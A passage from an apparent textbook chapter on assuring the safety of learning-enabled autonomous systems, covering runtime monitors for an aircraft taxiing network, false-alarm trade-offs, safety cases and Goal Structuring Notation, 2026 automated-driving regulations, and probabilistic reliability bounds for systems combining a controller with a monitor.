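But an input's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is safe. A freshly painted runway may look new to a network that handles it well. One of the collision-avoidance failures that Bak and Tran found involved an angle jumping from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values are ordinary inputs, so a detector that checked each one separately would be unlikely to raise an alarm.

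### A monitored aircraft on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing system that combines these ideas. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and the estimate guides the steering. Aviation rules require developers to show that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Nobody can show this for the network by tracing its code back to requirements, so Cofer's team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built an architecture meant to keep any unexpected behaviour by the network from affecting safety.

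Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocities over time. It is the preferred source, but its errors accumulate, so an error of 0.1 metres per second becomes 6 metres after a minute.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
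- The inertial monitor works from measured accelerations and serves as a last resort. Its errors grow with the square of time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses that monitor's estimate to command normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses the result to decide when it can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

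The system includes a slower speed because an aircraft that stops unnecessarily blocks a runway. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft may not have to stop.

For the tests, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the architecture can keep an aircraft safe when unfamiliar light makes the network steer badly. Cofer gives no counts of runs, missed hazards or needless stops, so they don't show how reliably it does this.

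Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network itself. If the monitors can locate the aircraft, why not use them to steer it? One reason is that checking often needs less precision than steering. A position estimate that is off by several metres may be good enough for keeping an aircraft on a wide runway but not for following the centreline. This advantage mostly disappears on a city street, where a monitor would have to recognise a pedestrian about as well as the main system does.

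Regulators are still working out what to require. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing later demonstrated experimental taxiing and runway-safety systems in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, addresses a machine-learning system at aviation's most demanding level of software assurance.

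### The price of false alarms

Suppose a monitor makes 10 checks a second, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In an hour it makes 36,000 checks and raises about 36 false alarms. If a real hazard arises once in 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 36,000 false alarms for every real hazard.

Engineers can raise the threshold, but the monitor then misses more hazards. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for harmless inputs and 4 for dangerous ones.

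| Alarm threshold | False alarms per hour | Dangerous inputs missed at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 819 | 2% |
| 3.09 | 36 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 84% |

Another remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row, which delays the response by 0.2 seconds. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to one in about 28,000 hours. In practice, five seconds of glare on a camera can produce 50 false alarms in succession, which the rule does not filter out. At 20 metres per second, the car also covers another 4 metres during the delay, so the switching boundary has to move outwards.

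Needless fallbacks can cause accidents, since another vehicle may run into a car that brakes for no reason. Suppose a monitor prevents one crash every 100,000 hours, and each false alarm makes the car stop. At 36 false alarms an hour, the car makes 3.6 million needless stops for each crash prevented. The monitor does more harm than good if, on average, more than one of those stops causes an equally serious crash.

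### When an alarm does not help

An accurate alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next. One of Sha's examples is a pump that gives patients morphine when they press a button. The patient is the component nobody can verify, but the pump has an easy fallback, which is to refuse the dose. Fallbacks are harder for an aircraft in flight because it cannot simply stop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land by itself, without GPS and without hitting the walls. A fallback like that is itself a system that makes decisions over time, so it needs its own validation.

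Monitors can also share a weakness with the system they monitor. In the taxiing system, both the network and the computer-vision monitor depend on camera images, so fog could cause errors in both, but it would not affect GPS. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes laboratory cars that sometimes collided while relying on a camera system that could get their positions wrong. Crenshaw changed the camera system to also report its confidence in each position, and the cars stopped when confidence was low. This works only if confidence falls when the position is wrong. Developers who monitor the written reasoning of language models face a similar difficulty, because the model being monitored produces the evidence.

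Separating the monitor from the main software removes some shared faults. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small unmanned aircraft in which the safety functions ran independently of the autopilot. But a monitor on a separate computer will still make the same mistake as the main software if both read the same faulty sensor.

Even a good monitor does not by itself show before deployment that the risk is acceptable. Suppose the main controller creates h hazards per hour, the monitor misses a share m of them, and the fallback fails in a share u of the rest. Suppose also that there are f needless fallbacks per hour, each of which causes an accident with probability q. The accident rate is then

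h × [m + (1 − m) × u] + f × q.

If m and u are both 1% and needless fallbacks are harmless, the monitor cuts the accident rate by a factor of about 50. To meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the main controller would then have to create a hazard no more than once in 20 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 60 million hours without a hazard. A proof that the monitor works can support a tighter bound on the risk, but only together with evidence about the controller, the fallback and the sensors. That evidence has to come from tests, simulation and analysis.

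## What a safety case contains

Developers use a safety case to set out what all this evidence shows when taken together. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the argument from the whole case, which also includes the test reports, proofs and other documents the argument refers to. It treats a safety case as one type of assurance case, since engineers can use the same structure to argue for other properties of a system, such as security.

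A safety case complements testing and proof. A test report might record that a collision avoidance system had three collisions in 10,000 simulated encounters. The report would not show whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones, whether the aircraft carry the version of the software that was tested, or whether three collisions are too many. The developers answer those questions in the safety case, with evidence for each answer.

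Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the task of justifying trust in a system into four claims:

1. The requirements match what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

In the toy collision problem, a bug-free program for the rule of thumb makes claim 4 true, but claim 3 is still false. With TCAS, claim 2 became less accurate as air traffic grew. Formal proof can establish claims 3 and 4, but claims 1 and 2 need other evidence because they concern people's intentions and the physical world.

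### From the top claim down

A usable top claim specifies the version of the system, its operational domain and the acceptable level of risk. Nobody can test the claim that "the collision avoider is safe", because it gives no conditions and no limit on risk. The simulated risk of TCAS differed by a factor of more than 100 between sets of encounters, so a limit on the risk per encounter means little unless the claim also defines the encounters.

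Developers are rarely free to choose the acceptable level of risk. American aviation guidance sets it at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures, and at 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for the next two levels of severity. Rushby points out that these numbers are only aids to judgement. The underlying requirement is that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, and that no single fault may cause one. Some other industries require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Car makers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which leaves open how much risk is reasonable.

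The next part is the hazard analysis, in which engineers look for every failure or circumstance that could make the top claim false. They then argue that the design eliminates each hazard or makes it sufficiently unlikely or harmless. The conclusion follows only if the list of hazards is complete, so Rushby adds an explicit sub-claim that it is. Stating this does not make it true, but it obliges the developers to explain how they searched for hazards, how carefully they searched, and how well the method has worked in the past.

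Sub-claims divide the top claim into parts that someone can check. In what Rushby calls a reasoning step, engineers derive a claim from narrower claims, and a reviewer checks whether the narrower claims imply it. In an evidential step, engineers support a claim directly with tests, proofs or records, and the reviewer checks whether this evidence is strong enough. Evidence often needs its own support. For example, a test can be no more reliable than its oracle, the procedure that decides whether a run passed. If the oracle measures separation with the same faulty altitude data that the collision avoider uses, it will pass runs that should fail.

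Developers also list their assumptions. The simulations of ACAS X assumed that every pilot followed the first advice after five seconds. Adelard, a British company that makes safety-case software, defines an assumption as a statement that the argument itself does not support, sometimes because another organisation is responsible for it. Rushby prefers to write assumptions as ordinary sub-claims, which need evidence like any others.

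Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A record showing that pilots often take ten seconds to respond would be a defeater for the ACAS X assumption. The developers must answer such defeaters and also say how they will revise the case when the system, its surroundings or their knowledge changes.

### Drawing the argument

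A written safety argument can run to hundreds of pages, so many developers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly proposed at the University of York. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes GSN as a way to explain how the available evidence supports a top-level claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the current version.

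A GSN diagram runs from top to bottom. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. A parallelogram below a goal gives the strategy for dividing it, such as "argue over each cause of collision", and arrows lead from there to narrower goals. Circles at the bottom, called solutions, refer to evidence such as a hardware reliability report. Boxes at the side define the operational context, state assumptions or explain why the developers chose a strategy. A diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

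The diagram makes it easier to find gaps and see which claims depend on which evidence. But the boxes contain ordinary language, and an arrow between two boxes does not prove that one claim follows from the other.

### A fragment for the collision avoider

Suppose the developers of a collision avoider like the one in the toy problem claim that at most 10 in every 10,000 encounters between two aircraft in the chosen airspace end in a collision. They divide this top claim according to what happened during the encounter. The limits and data in this example are invented.

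| Collisions in encounters where… | Limit per 10,000 encounters | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| the policy has accurate altitude data, a prompt pilot and a working computer | 4 | Simulations of the policy; flight tests of how quickly the aircraft responds | A heavily loaded aircraft responds more slowly than the simulated one |
| the altitude data contain a large error | 2 | Records of altimeter errors; simulations that include them | The simulator draws a new error every second, but a real fault lasts for the whole encounter |
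| the pilot responds late or not at all | 3 | Recordings from service; trials in a flight simulator | In the trials, no controller gave a conflicting instruction |
| the computer fails and a simple backup takes over | 1 | Records of computer failures; proof of the switching logic; tests with injected faults | One power fault disables both the computer and the backup |

Every collision belongs to at least one of the four groups, so the total risk cannot exceed the sum of the four limits, even if the causes are related. A collision that involves both a faulty altimeter and a slow pilot counts twice, which makes the sum a more conservative estimate of the risk.

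The simulations described earlier are not enough to support the policy claim. They produced 3 collisions in 10,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8 in 10,000, more than twice the limit. If the developers ran 200,000 simulations and counted 60 collisions, the estimate would be the same, but the upper end of the interval would fall to about 3.9 in 10,000. They would also have to add to the simulations the small altitude errors that count as "accurate", because the toy model has none.

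Suppose recordings show that pilots respond late or not at all in 3% of encounters, and that 1% of simulations with such responses end in a collision. That gives 3 collisions in 10,000 encounters, which is exactly the limit. But the recordings may contain few cases in which a controller contradicted the system, as happened over Überlingen. The developers could run trials with conflicting instructions. They could also train crews to follow the system whatever the controller tells them, but would then need evidence that crews do so under pressure.

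A reviewer might also ask what happens when a third aircraft is nearby. Stress tests of ACAS X showed that coordination between pairs of aircraft could fail in that situation. The top claim could still be true because it covers only two aircraft, but it would give no assurance about flights in crowded airspace. The developers would then have to extend the argument or restrict where the system may operate.

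### When is an argument good enough?

Rushby borrows an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck because she never checked that the clock was running. Similarly, a system can be safe even though its safety case is poor, and years without an accident may hide the weakness in the case.

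Rushby proposes a demanding standard, which he calls indefeasibility. The developers must have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that they cannot imagine any new information that would change their conclusion. In practice, they must answer every known doubt, or defeater, by changing the system, changing the argument, or showing that the doubt is unfounded. Rushby recommends recording the doubts and responses in the case so that later reviewers can check them. He also wants several reviewers with different points of view, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

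The standard applies to reasoning as well as evidence. Rushby argues that the sub-claims in a finished case should logically imply the claim above them. If they only suggest it, some assumption must be missing. Developers should write that assumption down if they know what it is. If they don't know, they cannot judge how much doubt it introduces.

Other researchers accept that some doubt will remain in the reasoning and deal with it separately. Following earlier work by Richard Hawkins and others, Loba and colleagues separate the argument that the system's risk is acceptable from a second argument for trusting the first. They call an argument sound if experts judge that the developers have reduced the remaining uncertainty enough. Rushby thinks this separation is a mistake because the reasons for trusting a step should accompany that step. He also notes Hawkins's observation that developers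 tend to add such supporting claims "just in case", which makes the argument long and hard to follow.

The disagreement is partly about whether to put the doubt in the claims or in the reasoning that connects them. Rushby concedes that nobody can be certain, and the sub-claim "these are the only hazards" is about as doubtful as the incomplete reasoning it repairs. His approach shows reviewers exactly what they have to believe, but it depends on their imagination, since a case can answer every known doubt and still omit a hazard nobody has thought of.

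Rushby says that his standard is credible only when engineers can predict both the system and its surroundings. Aircraft manufacturers restrict their software to make it more predictable. As an aircraft moves from slow flight in dense air to fast flight in thin air, its controls need different settings. One adaptive program could adjust them continuously, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable. Manufacturers instead use as many as 30 separately certified sets of control rules, with further rules for moving smoothly between them. A driverless car's developer could perhaps restrict the software in a similar way, but could not control how cyclists behave.

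### What acting over time adds

Some hazards arise only through interaction, even when every component meets its own requirements. Analyzing one aircraft alone would not have found the three-aircraft failures of ACAS X. Developers therefore have to look for hazards in the system's interactions with everyone around it, as well as in its parts.

The claims also have to cover whole trajectories. In a safety case, the proof that the ACAS Xu networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain head-on encounters would be good evidence for a narrow sub-claim about single outputs, but it would not follow that the aircraft stay apart. A reviewer could point out that faulty inference without questioning the proof.

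Most evidence about trajectories comes from a simulator, so the case needs a separate claim that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. For the first row of the table, the developers would compare the simulated climb with flight recordings at different weights and altitudes. For the third row, they would compare simulated pilots with real ones. A simulator that passes one comparison may fail the other, and a good match in ordinary encounters is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in the unusual ones that lead to collisions.

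Updates are another difficulty. Suppose the developers replace the policy with one that gives advice later in order to reduce nuisance alerts. They have to repeat the policy simulations, but they can keep the altimeter records and probably the proof of the switching logic. It is less clear whether they can keep the recordings of pilots, because crews who receive fewer alerts may trust them more and respond faster, or may be less practised and respond more slowly. The links in the argument help the developers find the claims that depend on the old policy, but only if somebody noticed those dependencies when writing the case.

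A case helps little with such decisions if developers write it only after finishing the design. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, say that this practice is widespread in the car industry. Developers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have, and may discover a gap when it is expensive to fix. Kelly recommended three versions instead: a preliminary one after a review of the requirements, an interim one after the initial design and early validation, and an operational one before the system enters service. For example, an early draft of the aircraft fragment would have shown, before anyone ran the pilot trials, that they needed a controller.

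### Indicators that can refute a claim

Once the system is in service, developers can use safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to compare what happens with the predictions in the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count possible precursors to harm, such as near misses.

In the aircraft fragment, the developers assumed that pilots respond late or not at all in 3% of encounters, or about 30 in 1,000. If they counted 60 in 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the collision rate after a poor response stayed the same, the pilot group would then account for 6 collisions in 10,000 encounters, and the total would rise from 10 to 13. The developers would know that the argument no longer supported the top claim, even though they would expect only about one collision in the 1,000 encounters they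 observed.

A satisfactory indicator proves much less, because even if pilots respond poorly in exactly 3% of encounters, those responses may be more dangerous than the simulated ones. The choice of indicator also needs evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission presented a test of several indicators in October 2026. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people's ordinary driving.

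The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time until a collision at current speeds scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one normal stretch of driving, ranking them by distance would identify the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. This is encouraging, but the data come from human drivers. A driverless car that reacts faster might follow other vehicles more closely without the same increase in risk, so developers would have to repeat the test with data from automated vehicles.

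### Three frameworks

The traditional alternative to a safety case is a fixed list of required evidence. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. Software whose failure would have only minor effects has 26 objectives, 5 of which need independent checks. Rushby wrote in 2017 that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in developing software from its requirements, although some had involved flawed requirements. But nobody fully understood why the list worked, which makes it hard to decide what to change for a learning system. A safety case requires developers to explain why they chose their evidence.

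UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. According to Loba and colleagues, it requires a case based on claims and addresses the developer's safety culture, but does not prescribe a process for building the argument. Leaving the process open suits an assessor who judges products with very different designs, though it gives a developer starting from nothing less help with the order of the work.

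Loba and colleagues explain that Hawkins and his co-authors link each assurance activity to a template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in SACE, the University of York's guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments. The activity's output fills in part of the template, so developers build the safety argument as they design the system. A template makes developers less likely to forget a familiar topic, but they still have to judge whether its reasoning is valid for their system.

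Waymo wrote its published framework for its own driverless cars. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) summarises the framework as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each. It then assesses whether the criteria suit the overall goal and whether the evidence is trustworthy and representative. The results are predictions until deployment, after which Waymo compares them with what happens on the road and revises both the cars and its methods.

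Loba and colleagues distinguish a product argument, which is based on features of the vehicle, from a process argument, which is based on how its developers built and assessed it. The miles Waymo has driven with old software belong mainly in the process argument. UL 4600 gives an assessor grounds for rejecting a weak case, and SACE helps developers construct a case. Of the three, Waymo's approach gives the most detailed account of how to update the conclusion as experience accumulates, but it is the only one that a developer designed for its own product.

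Outsiders can rarely check how well a company has applied any of these methods. Loba and colleagues note that manufacturers' public safety reports often leave their argument implicit. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, has published the structure of its argument in a form similar to GSN, but not the evidence for its claims.

### What regulators now require

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, both on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. As Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, manufacturers must submit a documented safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and support it with simulation,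 closed-track tests and driving on real roads. They also need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. These duties extend to suppliers and software developers.

The forum's vote did not bring either text into force everywhere. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) still called the regulation a draft in a formal notice dated 30 July 2026. It becomes binding unless more than one fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Even then, it will not apply in countries that have objected to it or postponed it.

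Regulation 26 is part of a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published while the regulation was still a draft, explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing. The June vote therefore did not by itself require an American manufacturer to submit a safety case.

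Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore choose evidence that suits their design, but the approval authority has a harder job because its staff have to judge an argument the manufacturer wrote.

They will also have to judge the standard of comparison. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs sets the required level of safety at no less than that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would explain how they determine this level. They could use data about drivers, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with different benchmarks, and the dispute over Waymo's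 results in San Francisco shows that the choice of benchmark can change the result of the comparison considerably.

Officials were still finding gaps in the rules in the autumn of 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan proposed studying whether cars driven by a single AI model need separate rules, because investigators may not be able to tell why such a model made a decision. An earlier proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A reviewer needs this kind of information to judge the claim that a simulator is accurate enough.

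Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. The Act leaves the detailed conditions for authorisation to later regulations.

In the United States, NHTSA began work in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The planned topics include safety cases, safety management and monitoring after deployment. The agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

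## Combining the evidence in one argument

Operating experience, simulation, proof and monitoring are used to answer different questions. Each depends on an assumption that it cannot be used to check, but that can often be checked with another kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Assumption it cannot check | Evidence that can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating experience | How often has the system failed in the conditions it has met? | The next version and the next conditions will resemble the last ones | Simulation and proof for a new version; monitoring for new conditions |
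| Simulation | How often, and in what ways, does the system fail if disturbances follow the model? | Real disturbances follow the model | Operating experience |
| Formal proof | Can the system fail in any case the model allows? | The model allows for everything that can happen | Monitoring; tests on the real hardware |
| Monitoring | Is the system about to leave the range in which it is safe? | The fallback works from wherever the alarm comes | Formal proof; tests with injected faults |

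An engineer who has simulated 10,000 encounters needs recordings of real encounters to check whether the simulated ones resemble them. Simulating another 10,000 would not answer that question. Importance sampling would reduce the computation needed to count simulated collisions, but it would not answer the question either. Developers need a safety case mainly because it sets out which assumptions each conclusion depends on and what supports those assumptions.

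*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) uses one kind of evidence to check another in this way. Autoware is open-source software for driverless cars, and one part of it turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. That code is too complicated to prove theorems about directly, so Ishii adapted a simpler model, in which the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within certain limits, and proved that a vehicle in the model stays close to its planned path and speed. The proof applies to the real software only while its commands respect those limits, so Ishii recorded the software's signals in two simulators and checked the limits with a script. The software reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. These runs covered one simple driving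 task on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, so evidence from the road is still needed to show whether a real car would also respect the limits.

The scheme fails if two kinds of evidence share an assumption that one of them is supposed to check. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary lorry, the monitor switched to the fallback at 60 metres, a distance calculated for a dry road. If engineers used the same braking model in the proof that the fallback stops in time and in the simulator that tests the monitor, all three kinds of evidence would be consistent, but the car would still hit the lorry on a wet road.

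Checks may also come too late, because recordings of rare encounters accumulate only after the system enters service. And no kind of evidence is likely to test an assumption that nobody has noticed. The value of combined evidence therefore depends on how the doubts about its parts are related, and simple probability can make this relationship precise.

### A tested controller and a monitor that may be perfect

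In the early 1990s, assessors had to judge the reliability of the system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's primary part contained about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary part was hard-wired and much simpler. Either part could shut down the reactor on its own.

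As with redundant software, assessors cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex systems. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) provides a way around this problem when one system is very simple. Assessors estimate the probability that the simple system is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A system is perfect if it never has a critical failure, however long it operates.

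Suppose the developers of the toy collision avoider add a monitor, and count its fallback as part of it. Let p_A be the probability that the main controller fails in a random encounter, and p_B the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. A perfect monitor prevents every collision, so a collision requires the controller to fail and the monitor to be imperfect.
2. An imperfect monitor might still prevent some collisions, but the assessors assume pessimistically that it prevents none.
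3. The monitor is either perfect in all encounters or imperfect in all of them. If the assessors know p_A, learning that the monitor is imperfect tells them nothing more about whether the controller will fail in the next encounter.

It follows that

P(collision) ≤ P(controller fails | monitor imperfect) × P(monitor imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

In simulation, the controller had 3 collisions in 10,000 runs. The 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. (The limit of 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ given earlier belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) If the assessors have 1% doubt that the monitor is perfect, the bound is

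7.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 7.8 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one collision in 128,000 encounters. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take about 385,000 encounters without a collision.

Using the upper limit is cautious. Littlewood and Rushby's formula instead uses the average of the assessors' beliefs about p_A. If they considered every value equally plausible before the simulations, that average is now about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁶.

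The result holds only under demanding conditions. Test encounters must occur in the same proportions as in service, and the oracle must recognise every failure. The controller and monitor must share almost no machinery. The 1% doubt must cover every way the monitor could be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof does not make a monitor perfect, because the specification behind the proof may be wrong. If the monitor fails even once in testing, the claim of perfection is false and the developers have to replace it.

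No perfect monitor can exist for the toy problem with random pushes, since some collisions are unavoidable. The developers could use the bound for encounters in which the pushes stay below some limit, but they would then have to add the probability of encounters in which a push exceeds it. The bound also leaves out accidents that the monitor causes by intervening needlessly, which Littlewood and Rushby treat in a separate calculation.

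Nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be related. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the developers understood the problem well, in which case p_A is 3 × 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 0.25%. If the developers misunderstood part of it, p_A is 8 × 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 4%. The averages are 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 1%, as before, and their product is 4 × 10⁻⁶. But the correct bound is the average of the two products, 7 × 10⁻⁶. It is higher because the assessor expects a worse controller and a worse monitor to occur together.

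Littlewood and Rushby argue that such dependence can come only from faults that affect both parts, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They propose a separate probability C for these faults and assume that the system always fails if one exists. For a small C, the bound becomes approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, also the limit that British guidance recommends for shared faults in civil nuclear systems. With the cautious figure for the controller, the total is then 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than half of it from shared faults. Better testing of the controller or a more thorough proof of the monitor could not bring the total below 10⁻⁵.

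Perfection is also a demanding requirement for a monitor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a "quasi-perfect" monitor in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Rushby explains a related idea, quasi fault-freeness, which means that a system either has no faults or has only a tiny probability of failing.

### What test runs add to earlier confidence

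Proof, review and careful design can give engineers some confidence that a system has no faults before they test it. The 3/p rule ignores that confidence. Rushby includes it by separating the chance that a system is faulty from the chance that a faulty system fails:

P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure | faulty)

According to Rushby, early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that every protection system was faulty and relied on testing to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that a system had no faults, testing to 1 in 100 would have supported the same conclusion with much less testing. American aviation guidance seems to rest on the opposite assumption, that any fault will cause a failure. To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ on that basis, engineers would have to be 99.9999999% confident that there are no faults, and that much confidence is not believable.

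Small doubts matter a great deal in such calculations. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 runs. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system fails on every run. The chance of failure on the next run is then about 1%, a hundred times the expert's upper limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to draw cautious conclusions when an expert can defend only a limited claim like this one.

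Conservative Bayesian inference combines such a claim with test results. Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before testing, but engineers can rarely justify one. In the conservative version, they supply only the part they can defend, and the method fills in the rest to give the most pessimistic prediction.

Suppose they are 90% confident that a piece of switching logic has no faults, and it then completes 1,000 runs without failing. Let q be the failure probability that it would have if it were faulty. Bayes' rule gives

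P(next run fails) = 0.1 × q × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The engineers do not know q, but they can try different values.

| A faulty system would fail once in… | Chance that it passes 1,000 runs | Chance of failure on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 0.004% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 runs | 37% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 runs | 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and one that rarely causes failures adds little risk. The risk on the next run is highest when q is between these extremes, at about 1 in 960, where it reaches 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is an upper bound whatever the engineers believe about faulty systems.

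Without prior confidence, there is no useful bound, because the worst prior might be certainty that the system fails in half of all runs, which no amount of successful testing can change. Engineers can avoid this by assuming beforehand that all failure rates are equally plausible, which puts the risk after 1,000 runs without failure at about 1 in 1,000. But this assumption also needs a justification, and the resulting risk is about 25 times as high as the bound with 90% prior confidence.

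The bound depends heavily on the engineers' prior confidence. It is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ if they start with 50% confidence and 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ if they start with 99%. Reducing doubt from 10% to 1% lowers the bound about as much as doing ten times as many test runs. A proof can therefore be worth thousands of runs, but only if engineers can show that it justifies 99% confidence rather than 90%. The test runs must also be independent and resemble real use, and the software must stay the same. This method does not apply to the toy controller, because its collisions have already shown that it can fail.

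The same reasoning suggests why aircraft certification works even though nobody can test for a billion hours. Under the worst prior, a system with 90% prior confidence and 1,000 runs without failure has at least a 97.4% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure, and at least a 92.7% chance of completing the next 10,000. The chance never falls below 90%, however long the system operates.

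Rushby points out that when an aircraft type enters service, regulators need confidence only about its first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than its whole life, which could mean 100 million to a billion flights. If no failures occur in those months, that experience supports confidence in the next period, when the fleet is larger. Promptly investigating and repairing any faults that appear also helps. Even so, if regulators approved ten types with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one to contain a fault.

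### When two arguments share an assumption

Developers can also support one claim with two separate arguments, hoping that if one is wrong the other will still be right. Suppose one argument for the collision avoider comes from simulation and the other from flight trials. Each has a residual doubt of 10%, which is the probability that the claim is false after the developers have weighed the evidence for it. If the reasons for doubt are unrelated, both arguments fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

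Now suppose that both arguments rely on the same altimeter records and that there is a 5% chance that the records are wrong. The 10% doubt about each argument includes this 5%. If d is the doubt that remains when the records are right, then

0.05 + 0.95 × d = 0.10,

so d is about 5.3%. The probability that both arguments fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × d² ≈ 5.3%.

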